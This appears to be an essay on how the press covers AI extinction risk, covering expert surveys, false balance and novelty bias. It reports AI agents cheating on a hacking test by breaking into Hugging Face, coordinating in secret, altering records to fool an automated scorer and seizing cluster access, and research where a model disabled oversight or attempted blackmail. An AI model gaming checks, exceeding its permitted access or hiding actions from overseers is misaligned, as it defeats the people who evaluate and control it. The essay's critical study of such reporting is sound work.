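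The science writer Philip Ball distrusts a different set of experts, the people inside AI companies. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%, backing a warning from a former Anthropic employee, Jacob Coxon. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Ball (2026) argued that people who work in AI are not gurus, that most of their predictions have been wrong, and that working in the industry makes them less reliable as commentators. He thinks both men are sincere but complains that journalists don't press them. When CNN asked Coxon how AI could lead to extinction, he cited a recent incident in which an OpenAI model got out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Ball said he could have told that story himself, and that nobody seemed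 curious about how Hubinger had arrived at his number.

Some sociology supports Ball, but only on half of what he says. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, advise scepticism towards assessments of a technology by anyone with a financial or political stake in it. They also cite research suggesting that the people closest to a technology are usually more uncertain about it than people one step removed. If so, insiders who admit to doubts may deserve more trust than confident outsiders.

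A financial interest also has to favor a claim to be a reason for doubting it. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It warns of a real risk that development will outrun people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and asks the US government to support international tools for slowing development. A wish to sell AI doesn't explain their signing very well, although a company might welcome a slowdown that also applied to its rivals. Insiders can also study models before the public sees them. Ball's objection is strongest as a test for reporters to apply. An insider's job title adds nothing to a claim if the insider, when pressed, can offer only what was in the newspapers.

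Some researchers would rather consult people with a record of accurate predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* therefore polls "superforecasters" alongside AI experts. But forecasters build their records on questions that resolve within a few years, and no one could ever be credited with correctly predicting human extinction.

### What surveys of researchers found

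Reporters who want to know where the field stands usually turn to a survey. The best known is by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes its 2023 round. O'Donovan and colleagues, at University College London (UCL), ran a larger survey the following year. The most recent detailed study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), used the Delphi method, in which experts answer over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds.

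| | When | Whom they asked | Answers | What they asked for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | authors at six leading AI publication venues | 2,778 (15% of those contacted) | probability of extinction or something comparable |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | June–July 2024 | authors of AI preprints | 4,260 (4.3%) | the one thing about AI that worries them most |
| Field | published 2025 | mostly authors at one machine learning conference | 111 (10%) | agreement with nine statements |
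| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* | late 2025 | international AI experts | 272 | probability that each of 24 risks turns catastrophic by 2030 |

In 2023 AI Impacts asked how likely it was that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who got this version gave a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Everyone else got one of two variants, one of which asked only about the next hundred years. The median was 5% for one variant and 10% for the other.

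The gap between the median and the mean shows how divided the field is. Half of the respondents answered 5% or less, so the other half must have averaged at least 27% for the overall mean to reach 16.2%. If more than a third had answered 50% or higher, those answers alone would have pushed the mean above 16.2%. So at least two thirds of these researchers thought AI would probably not destroy or permanently disempower humanity, though many of them still thought the chance was alarmingly large. In an earlier version of the paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) reported that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction.

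Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an invitation to take the survey after reading its questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he complained that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking researchers for a probability treats them as if they had privileged access to the future and hides how uncertain they are.

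Katja Grace, who leads the survey, answered such complaints in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, so people worried about extinction had no special reason to accept. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few sceptics can have quit partway through. Her best evidence is that respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%, so an influx of worried researchers cannot have produced the headline figure.

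That is a good defence of the sample, but it casts doubt on the answers, because people who could barely remember thinking about the subject gave the same median answer as the field as a whole. Many of them probably wrote 5% to mean something like "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out". Grace herself says the answers are not reliable forecasts. She thinks they matter because people used to assume that nobody who worked in AI was worried, and the survey shows otherwise.

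The UCL survey seems to point the other way. Only 3% of researchers named existential risk when asked what one thing worried them most about AI. Malicious use came first (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Another 4% named alignment and control, which the UCL team counted separately, though loss of control is a common account of how extinction might happen. Ananya Karanam, a member of the team, wrote up the results under the title *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* and answered, "Our survey suggests not".

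The survey can't show that. A researcher could put the chance of extinction at 10% and still name misinformation as their greatest worry, because that harm is already here. The 3% figure is good evidence that researchers do not share the priorities of the most alarmed people in public life, but it is weak evidence of how likely they think extinction is. The low response rate is another weakness. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the questionnaire. They analysed answers from 4,260 people, 4.3% of the 99,516 they invited.

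Wording can also make a survey sound much more alarming. In the Delphi study, experts judged 18 of 24 risks more than 10% likely to have catastrophic outcomes by 2030 if nothing changes. But "catastrophic" includes more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, and a single severe hurricane can cost that much. The choice of respondents matters even more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed people who had chosen to attend an evening event on the subject at Harvard. Before it began, they answered a close adaptation of the 2023 extinction question, and their median answer fell in the 40% to 60% band, about ten times the researchers' figure.

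Opinion may have moved since. Tech Brew (2025) noted that the UCL fieldwork came before the release of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) reported a new survey in November 2026 in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. That is a view about policy, which a researcher could hold out of concern about jobs or cyberattacks rather than extinction. For extinction itself, people still rely on old figures. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), also from November, compares 241 AI models' answers to the 2023 question with those the researchers gave at the time.

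### The case against The AI Doc

In April 2026, the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt accused the documentary *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* of false balance in a Techdirt article, *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance*. The film had opened in American cinemas on 27 March. Its co-director Daniel Roher, who is about to become a father, interviews well-known people in AI to find out how frightened he should be. They include the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, critics of present harms such as Timnit Gebru, a couple of enthusiasts, and several people who expect disaster. Weiss-Blatt argued that the film presented itself as balanced but wasn't. She considered it a textbook case of treating unequal positions as equals to put Fei-Fei Li, a pioneering computer scientist, next to Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom she described as the author of Harry Potter fan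 fiction.

She has a point about Yudkowsky's own forecast. Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, talks in the film about the "abrupt extermination" of humanity and co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Most of the researchers surveyed in 2023 did not think such an outcome was likely, let alone nearly certain. A film would mislead its audience if it left them believing that scientists are evenly divided over this.

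Weiss-Blatt argues mainly from credentials, which works only because she chose Yudkowsky. Geoffrey Hinton, who has a Nobel Prize, also warns of extinction. If he took Yudkowsky's place, the contrast between a scientist and an amateur would disappear, but most of the warning would remain.

Her second complaint doesn't fit with the first. She says that the film opens with the worst predictions, gives "disproportionate authority" to the people most invested in alarm, and ends with a call to action from Tristan Harris, whom it presents as a moderate. Harris's organisation, the Center for Humane Technology, had received $500,000 from the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning group, for work that included "messaging cohesion" among people concerned with existential risk. If all this is right, the film is lopsided, and a fairer hearing for the other side would improve it. One could reasonably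 criticise the film for keeping up an appearance of balance while leaning to one side, but the remedy would still be more balance.

Weiss-Blatt defines false balance by the weight of evidence, and she assumes that the evidence overwhelmingly favours one side. The best support for this assumption comes from Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who reviewed the academic literature on AI and existential risk. They searched two large databases of peer-reviewed work in September 2024 and found 233 entries, of which 81 remained after they removed duplicates and irrelevant papers. At least two of the three reviewers read each paper. They describe a literature full of "bold yet often unsubstantiated claims". Many papers defined artificial general intelligence vaguely or assumed that machines would become conscious. Many gave probabilities and dates, but hardly any discussed where the chips, money or political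 support for such systems would come from.

This is a serious criticism of those 81 papers, and a reporter should be wary of treating a probability as scientific because it appeared in a journal. But the criticism doesn't establish that the risk is small, since a conclusion can be true even if the argument for it is bad. Bareis and colleagues searched indexed journals for phrases such as "existential risk" and "rogue AI", so they would have missed an experiment on how a real model behaves if its report used none of them. They also could not have included anything published in the two years since.

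Weiss-Blatt's factual corrections hold up better. In the film, Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research says that an Anthropic model learned by itself to blackmail a fictional employee. She replies that the researchers pressed the model hard and went through hundreds of prompts to get that result. Connor Leahy, who runs an AI company and campaigns for a long pause in development, says that selling a sandwich is more heavily regulated than AI development. She answers that consumer protection, discrimination and privacy laws already cover AI. Those laws mostly govern what people do with AI systems, so Leahy could reply that he was talking about building them, but Roher should have asked him. Several other reviewers thought Roher was too gentle with everyone, and one compared the first half to an overlong advertisement for the technology. Follow-up questions would have dealt with most of this, and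 Roher could have asked them without taking a view on how expert opinion divides.

### The same charge in reverse

Suppose a reporter is writing about Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Christiano said in September 2026 that he saw a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic, irreversible loss of control in the very near term. For balance, the reporter phones a professor who calls this science fiction, then gives each view two paragraphs. Readers will probably conclude that about half of the experts think the risk isn't real.

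People who think the press plays the risk down can cite evidence that many experts take it seriously. Most of Field's respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and many prominent scientists signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which ranks the danger alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers from companies and universities for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and 20 named the automation of AI research among the most severe risks.

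A sceptic would reply that lists of signatures don't show how widely a view is held, because nobody knows how many people read the statement and declined to sign, or what share of all company employees the 1,171 signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* represent. The 25 interviewees were leading figures, not a random sample, and the company and university researchers among them disagreed. "Should be concerned" is also a mild phrase. Many of Field's respondents also called such risks overstated, and 42% thought that AI better than the best human scientists was too far away to be worth worrying about.

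Whether the article is falsely balanced therefore depends largely on the professor's exact words. If the professor says that nobody sensible studies this, the article gives equal space to a view that most researchers reject, and the charge of false balance is fair. If the professor says that the danger is real in principle but exaggerated, the article pairs two views that each have wide support. A reporter could tell the cases apart by asking one more question, and could then add a sentence on how many researchers agree.

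Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) note in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that critics of the existential risk argument appear often in newspapers and blogs but hardly ever develop their case in academic journals. People who think a danger is imaginary seldom write papers about it, so counting papers overstates support for the existential risk argument. The gap therefore doesn't show that the press gives sceptics more space than their scholarship justifies. One of the paper's authors works at the Future of Life Institute.

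### Small chances and very large harms

Even a clear expert majority would not settle how much space the subject deserves. Under the argument from stakes, the possible loss is multiplied by its probability, which gives 400 million expected deaths at the 2023 median of 5%. One of the papers that Bareis and colleagues reviewed suggests that building AI agents on language models could reduce the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI to about 0.05%, which would still mean 4 million expected deaths. So a newspaper could think the 2023 respondents were a hundred times too pessimistic and still have reason to cover the subject regularly. Newspapers already reason this way when they lead with a one-in-ten chance that a hurricane will hit the city, and nobody accuses them of ignoring the nine forecasts in ten that it will miss.

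The main objection to the hurricane comparison is that meteorologists can check how often storms hit when they forecast a one-in-ten chance, and nobody can do that for extinction. Ball's complaint that Hubinger's number seemed to come out of thin air applies to most of the other estimates too. Bareis and colleagues add that giving a number makes a person look able to calculate the future. An editor therefore can't use the multiplication to determine the right amount of coverage, because the result is only as reliable as its weakest input.

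There is also a danger that such arguments lose their conditions when they are retold. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann, whom Bareis and colleagues cite, called this a "radical foreshortening of the conditional". For example, a researcher says that people might lose control of AI systems if the systems became much more capable and developers failed to align them. A headline may report the loss of control and leave out both conditions.

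Others object that attention is limited, so each front page about extinction displaces one about fraud or discrimination. Ball cites the worry of Jack Stilgoe, a co-author of the UCL survey, that talk of extinction is a convenient smokescreen. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct this argument and think it fails for lack of evidence. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold between 2022 and 2023, but the success of ChatGPT explains that more simply than talk of doom does. More money could also pay for work on both present and future harms. Their reply is more convincing about money than about newspapers, where space is limited. Critics who say extinction stories push out the others need to show that this happens.

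The argument from stakes also supports less than its users sometimes want. It justifies covering a small risk, but not giving half the time to someone who thinks the risk is 99%, just as a hurricane bulletin does not need a guest who is sure the city will be destroyed. Expected deaths also measure only the size of a problem, and an editor has to consider whether one more article would help anyone do something about it.

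### The positions that drop out

If a producer books Yampolskiy and Yann LeCun, whose estimates are at opposite ends of the range, neither guest will give the typical researcher's answer. A viewer who averages the two estimates will arrive at about 50%, ten times the median in the 2023 survey.

O'Donovan and colleagues describe a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao and colleagues, who sorted people by how much risk and how much benefit they saw in AI. The largest group, 40.9%, saw a lot of both. Another 20.6% were simply positive, and only 9.5% were sceptical. A debate between an optimist and a pessimist leaves out the largest group, unless the producer asks one of its members to argue only one side. The format also blurs differences among the worried, because their estimates look like answers to the same question when shown one after another on a screen. *Will AI kill us all—or just make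 mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) sets Hubinger's figure beside two others. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50% and gave no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

In their November 2026 essay on the missing quadrant, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan set out a position that this sort of debate leaves out. One camp expects superintelligence to remake society, and another defends the status quo. The three authors agree with the first camp that AI's capabilities will keep improving quickly. They also take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research, though they don't assume that this ends in superintelligence. Unlike the second camp, they call for institutional reform.

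In a two-sided programme, any one of them would probably be cast as the sceptic. The presenter would ask whether humanity is doomed, the guest would say no, and viewers would conclude that the guest saw nothing to worry about. The guest's views on reforming institutions would probably not come up, because the other guest would be there to argue about extinction.

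## Novelty and how AI safety findings become news

News programmes usually take up AI because of something new, and then book an optimist and a pessimist to discuss it. Editors prefer a first experiment to the one that repeats it, a break-in to a yearly count of break-ins, and a model that misbehaves to one that passes its test. Each story may be accurate, but these preferences favour first results, which often turn out to be wrong.

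If twenty small teams each test a different gene that has nothing to do with depression, about one of them will find a link by chance under the usual statistical standard, and only that team will have something to announce. When somebody repeats the study with more patients, the link shrinks or disappears, but by then the subject is no longer news.

### First results in the newspapers

Gonon, Konsman and colleagues (2012), in *Why Most Biomedical Findings Echoed by Newspapers Turn Out to be False*, examined newspaper coverage of research on attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. They took the ten studies from the 1990s that newspapers had covered most and followed the later research up to 2011. Seven of the ten were the first to address their question, and later work refuted or strongly weakened the findings of all seven.

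Ten studies can't settle much, so some of the same researchers tried again on a larger scale. In *Poor replication validity of biomedical association studies reported by newspapers*, Dumas-Mallet, Smith and colleagues (2017) started from 4,723 studies that linked a risk factor to one of twelve diseases. Other researchers had since pooled all of these studies in meta-analyses. The team searched a newspaper archive for coverage in the month after each study appeared. They counted a study as confirmed if it matched the meta-analysis on whether there was an effect and in which direction, and if its reported effect was no more than twice as large as the one in the meta-analysis.

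Newspapers covered 13.1% of first studies and 2.4% of later ones. Of the 405 first studies in the database, 174 found no effect, and newspapers covered none of those. Meta-analyses confirmed 18 of the 53 first studies that newspapers covered (34%) and 58 of the 103 later ones (56%).

Newspapers also rarely reported the corrections. They ran 234 articles about the 35 initial studies that meta-analyses later contradicted, but only four articles told readers that an earlier finding had been contradicted. All four concerned a 2003 paper in Science, which reported that a gene made people more prone to depression after stressful events. Newspapers had run 50 articles on that paper, but none on 11 failed attempts to replicate it.

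Newspapers covered studies in prestigious journals far more often. Within the most prestigious group they showed no significant preference for first results, though with only 83 studies the test could easily have missed one. Some of the filtering therefore happens at the journals. For risks that readers can do something about, such as smoking or eating red meat, newspapers covered later studies nearly as often as first ones (9.7% against 12.8%). For genes, brain scans and other things that readers can't change, they covered 1.2% of later studies and 13.1% of first ones. Alignment research probably belongs in the second group, since a newspaper reader has no obvious way to act on it.

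### Negative words and clicks

Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023), in *Negativity drives online news consumption*, analyzed headline experiments from Upworthy, a website known for click-bait. Its editors wrote several headlines for the same story and showed them to visitors at random. After filtering, the researchers had 12,448 experiments, with 53,699 headlines and about 2.8 million clicks. In a headline of average length, each additional negative word raised the click-through rate by 2.3%, and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%.

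Those percentages are relative to an average click-through rate of 1.39%, so one more negative word would add about three clicks for every 10,000 people who saw the headline. Other features of a headline can matter far more. For a story about a hoax agency, a headline with "fake" and "ridiculous" in it drew clicks from 0.65% of viewers, compared with 0.41% for one with "favorite" and "laughed", a gap too large for two or three negative words alone to explain.

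The experiments compared different headlines for the same story, so they show the effect of wording but not which stories editors choose. Upworthy was also an unusual publisher, and its headlines contained slightly more positive words than negative ones even though negative words drew more clicks. Still, random assignment makes this stronger evidence than most research on the subject, and *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* reports a similar pattern in sharing. These findings suggest that editors have a small incentive to choose "rogue" over "unexpected" in a headline.

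### The Hugging Face incident, from report to headline

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reported OpenAI's announcement that two of its models had done this to cheat on a test. A Reuters story in The Express Tribune, *OpenAI models 'go rogue'* (2026), described a single agent that escaped containment. Both were fair accounts of what OpenAI had disclosed.

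A fuller account came out on 26 August, when OpenAI published its own report alongside an outside one, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents had joined the attack.

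The report attached many caveats to this. The agents were taking a test of hacking skill, and the test's makers estimate that 30–40% of its targets are impossible to break in the permitted way. Agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and soon found one. But they believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and disqualify them, so they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which set the dates they could examine and could redact non-public information. They and the company agreed on seven questions, six of them close to ones METR had already proposed and one requested by OpenAI. The investigators took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. They relied on AI agents for much of the reading, and those agents made mistakes.

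The investigators were the first to simplify their findings, as they had to with such a long report. Greenblatt (2026), in a short post under the same title, reprinted their thread from X, which opened with the agents finding a universal cheat within four hours. In the thread, the investigators also gave the dates of the investigation and said that OpenAI had chosen those dates. The content of such summaries matters. *Causal interpretation of correlational studies*, which analysed medical news for German doctors, cites research that found newspapers mentioned a study's limitations more often when the press release did.

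Three general news stories show which conditions were included in the coverage. Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) was a long article for Fortune. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) was a short news item, and Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) was a numbered list.

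| Condition or uncertainty in the investigators' report | Forlini | Axios | Washington Examiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI limited the period they could study | kept | partly ("a narrow slice") | dropped |
| Many of the tasks were impossible | kept, as "a few" | only in an agent's message | dropped |
| Some usual safeguards were off | kept | dropped | dropped |
| The main motive was to learn how the scorer worked | kept | dropped | dropped |
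| Agents altered records to fool the automated scorer | kept | scorer not mentioned | scorer not mentioned |
| The altered records they found were small tests | dropped | dropped | dropped |
| AI agents did much of the analysis and made errors | dropped | kept, at the end | dropped |
| OpenAI could redact non-public information | dropped | dropped | dropped |

All three stories reported the numbers of agents (1,200), attackers (700) and messages (70,000). They reported facts about the setting less reliably, and facts about the quality of the evidence least reliably.

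The most damaging loss of detail concerns why the agents concealed their actions. The fifth discovery on the Axios list was that the agents "tried to cover their tracks", and it came straight after one headed "Nobody told the humans". Most readers would conclude that the agents were hiding from people. Wijk and colleagues found that whenever agents explained in their written reasoning why they wanted to alter records, they wanted to fool the scorer. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI was not running the check that the agents feared. The investigators found only rare and weak reasoning about evading humans, but cautioned that their search might have missed stronger cases. Researchers who fear a loss of control worry a great deal about systems that deceive their overseers, so readers who miss the distinction between fooling a scorer and hiding from people miss much of what they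 could learn about alignment from the incident.

Retellings of the story introduced smaller errors. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), published three days after the list, put the number of agents on the message board at "thousands" rather than 1,200. Defense One (2026) credited "hundreds" of agents with developing a technique for tampering with the records, but the investigators had counted at least a dozen developers and nearly a hundred agents that copied them. The Washington Examiner described the attack as lasting six days, although most of the attackers joined on 11 July and Hugging Face had shut out the last of them by the 13th. Not every error made things sound worse. Semafor's *OpenAI hack shows emergent AI risks* (2026) said that agents had considered alerting people in only six transcripts, the top of the investigators' range of three to six.

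Unlike the medical refutations, the correction to the July story got plenty of attention. Fast Company Middle East's *We finally know more about OpenAI’s rogue-agent incident* told readers that the agents had not been trying to steal test answers, "as originally reported". The headline also said that the incident was worse than people had thought, which probably explains the attention, since a correction that makes a story more alarming is itself news. The correction was also a little oversimplified. When the investigators had AI agents classify the motives of 100 attackers, 97 showed interest in the scorer, but 89 also showed interest in solutions or in other agents' work. Stealing answers or records was the main motive for roughly 30. The investigators had no time to check these classifications carefully.

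The source material was already dramatic. One agent wrote "OH MY GOD!" on finding the message board, and another asked a fellow agent whether it accepted "permadeath". The AI commentator thezvi (2026) also wrote excitedly about the events in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, and remarked that readers would have dismissed them as too on the nose in fiction. But AI agents had picked out many of these episodes from more material than a human could read in six days. The investigators feared that the agents that selected them had exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the attackers were, or had been too charitable about the attackers' deceptions. The investigators could not fully check some of the most vivid episodes.

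### Apes, anecdotes and scheming

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on AI "scheming", which means covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Vivid episodes misled that earlier field. Summerfield and Luettgau's team works at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, so it is unlikely to be hostile to the subject.

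The chimpanzee Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. A gorilla named Koko learned over a thousand signs. The press was delighted, and researchers collected the most impressive moments without asking how often an ape would produce them by chance. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange between his own chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers, and found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. In Nim's best-known long "sentence", he used sixteen signs to beg for an orange. Terrace had hoped that Nim would talk, but his results ended most of the funding for ape language research.

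Summerfield and colleagues see the same weaknesses in scheming research: too many anecdotes, too few control conditions, vague theories and words that attribute human mental states to machines. In one experiment they describe, researchers told a model to achieve its goal at all costs, saying that nothing else mattered. The researchers then let it discover that its developers wanted something different, and it sometimes disabled an oversight mechanism. Such a strong instruction looks rather like a trainer's prompt. Summerfield and colleagues say that the media have often reported such results in lurid terms. They conclude that the methods are too weak to support strong claims either way about whether models can scheme, but accept that there are good theoretical reasons to look.

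Some of this criticism fits the Hugging Face report, which relies on striking quotations and on AI-made classifications that nobody fully checked. The comparison fails in other ways, because nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and their instructions limited them to one specified way of breaking each target. The report also includes counts, and the investigators traced a random sample of messages to test how complete their records were. The more mundane explanation is that the agents were cheating to get a good score, which AI researchers call reward hacking, but it still involves 700 agents breaking into another company. Summerfield and colleagues liken Nim's begging to reward hacking, and offer it as the kind of mundane explanation that researchers should rule out.

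Safety researchers' best answer is their working methods, more than any rebuttal. METR (2025) had already searched models' written reasoning for reward hacking in its own tests and catalogued what it found. According to The Decoder, a news site about AI, METR responded to the July break-in by urging companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers. Terrace took a similar approach with Nim.

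Other safety researchers defend attention to a single case. One of the Hugging Face investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the break-in a major warning shot and possibly the last one people will get. One well-documented break-in disproves the claim that such things cannot happen, but it doesn't show how often they happen, and reporters who cite it should make clear which point they mean. This break-in would also be hard to repeat, because the model behind about 95% of the attacking agents was an internal prototype. OpenAI told the investigators that even its own researchers could no longer use it.

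### What never becomes a story

The medical studies suggest that favoring novelty exaggerates findings, because the follow-ups that went unreported mostly weakened the original claim. When follow-ups confirm a claim about risk, ignoring them hides the risk. A tenth report of models cheating on tests is stronger evidence than the first but much less newsworthy. METR's 2025 catalogue described models that knew their cheating went against users' intentions and cheated anyway, a year before the break-in showed the same behavior on a larger scale. The Decoder noted that METR had also documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies. A reporter could cover those incidents as a trend, but the trend has no single date.

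The Washington Examiner story ends with two sentences mentioning that Anthropic and Meta had reported similar incidents within the past month. This is arguably the most important fact in the article for judging AI risk, because a fault that appears at three companies is harder to blame on one company's carelessness. The outside investigation could not have supplied the missing context because its agreed scope excluded whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern.

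Coverage also depends on what somebody has documented. OpenAI reported that agents gained full administrator access to one of its research clusters between 13 and 19 July. Platformer, a technology newsletter, wrote that METR's investigation did not cover this incident and that OpenAI had said little about it. For people worried about losing control of AI, agents taking over part of their developer's systems may matter more than the attack on Hugging Face. But no outside investigators counted the agents or quoted their messages, so reporters had much less to work with.

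Null results are missing too, so readers can't tell how common a behaviour is. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, and most never used the message board. Yet of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was growing, more than 90% joined in. The behaviour looks unusual across all the agents but nearly universal among those that met others already doing it. Readers need both figures, along with the results of similar tests in which nothing went wrong. If newspapers treat AI findings as they treated the 174 null studies in medicine, hardly anyone outside the field will hear about those tests.

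## Dramatic sources and the extinction coverage of late 2026

When several sources could speak to the same point, reporters tend to pick the one whose own story will hold an audience, such as someone who has given up a career, someone who will give a startling probability for the end of the world, or someone in a public fight with a famous person. This preference for dramatic sources reflects factors that Galtung and Ruge listed in the 1960s, especially elite people and stories told through named individuals. It shaped much of the coverage in September 2026, when a resignation at Anthropic put human extinction on the evening news in the United States.

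### What makes a source dramatic

A source can be dramatic without offering new information. The blogger Sean Goedecke reminded readers who thought the September warnings were a publicity stunt that Eliezer Yudkowsky had been publishing papers on the danger since at least 2008. Fortune (2026) called the resignation at least the fifth notable safety-motivated exit or mass statement from the leading AI companies since 2023. An earlier one, the July staff letter *Pacing the Frontier*, had many signatures, which made it much stronger evidence that insiders were worried than one person's departure.

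News of the departure spread further, though. In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Forlini (2026) wrote that the researcher's warning might be the first of its kind to break into the mainstream. It reached a group chat she shares with reporters who don't cover technology, and one of them, an arts reporter, asked her what to do about the impending apocalypse. Timing explains some of this. The letter followed the first reports of the Hugging Face break-in, but the full account came out only at the end of August. Forlini and her editor also pointed to growing worries about jobs and data centres. It is unknown how much of the difference was due to who gave the warning.

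The preference for dramatic sources is also separate from false balance. A falsely balanced story misstates how support divides between two positions, whereas a dramatic source can mislead in a story with only one speaker. A dramatic source also doesn't have to hold a fringe view. Geoffrey Hinton became a dramatic source when he left Google and warned about the technology he had helped to build, and many researchers share some of his concerns. Dramatic sources can mislead readers because a speaker's personal story has no bearing on whether the speaker is right or typical.

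Numbers attract reporters for similar reasons. "More than 10%" fits in a headline, and it sounds calculated even if the speaker has published no calculation. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) explained that researchers may use such a figure as shorthand for deep uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. Most people hear it the way they would hear the odds of a plane crash. The article asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe.

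### From a resignation to a presidential "hoax"

On the evening of Tuesday 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years working on pretraining, the initial training of a model on an enormous body of data, first at OpenAI and for the last four months at Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, and that the people building AI sincerely thought it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He had also given an exclusive interview to The Wall Street Journal, which published its story within hours.

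Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment science lead, replied publicly that Coxon was correct. His post put the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade" (quoted in Newport, *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*). Hubinger added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic team, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees were more concerned. He said researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

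Broadcasters and websites covered the story the next day. Fox Business reported it that morning in *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* (McGreevy, 2026). CBS News ran *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026), and the San Francisco site SFist ran *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026). That evening, PBS News Hour aired *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026), a seven-minute interview with Amrith Ramkumar, a Wall Street Journal reporter who had spoken to Coxon. By then the post had more than 70 million views. A day later, Fortune put the count at over 150 million.

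The first prominent dismissals came on Thursday 10 September. The chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia said at a Goldman Sachs conference that people were talking so much about cybersecurity because that industry was about to launch products, according to Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026). Emil Michael, the US Defense Department's chief technology officer, told a defence industry conference that it was easy to get caught up in this sort of "doom loop", according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*.

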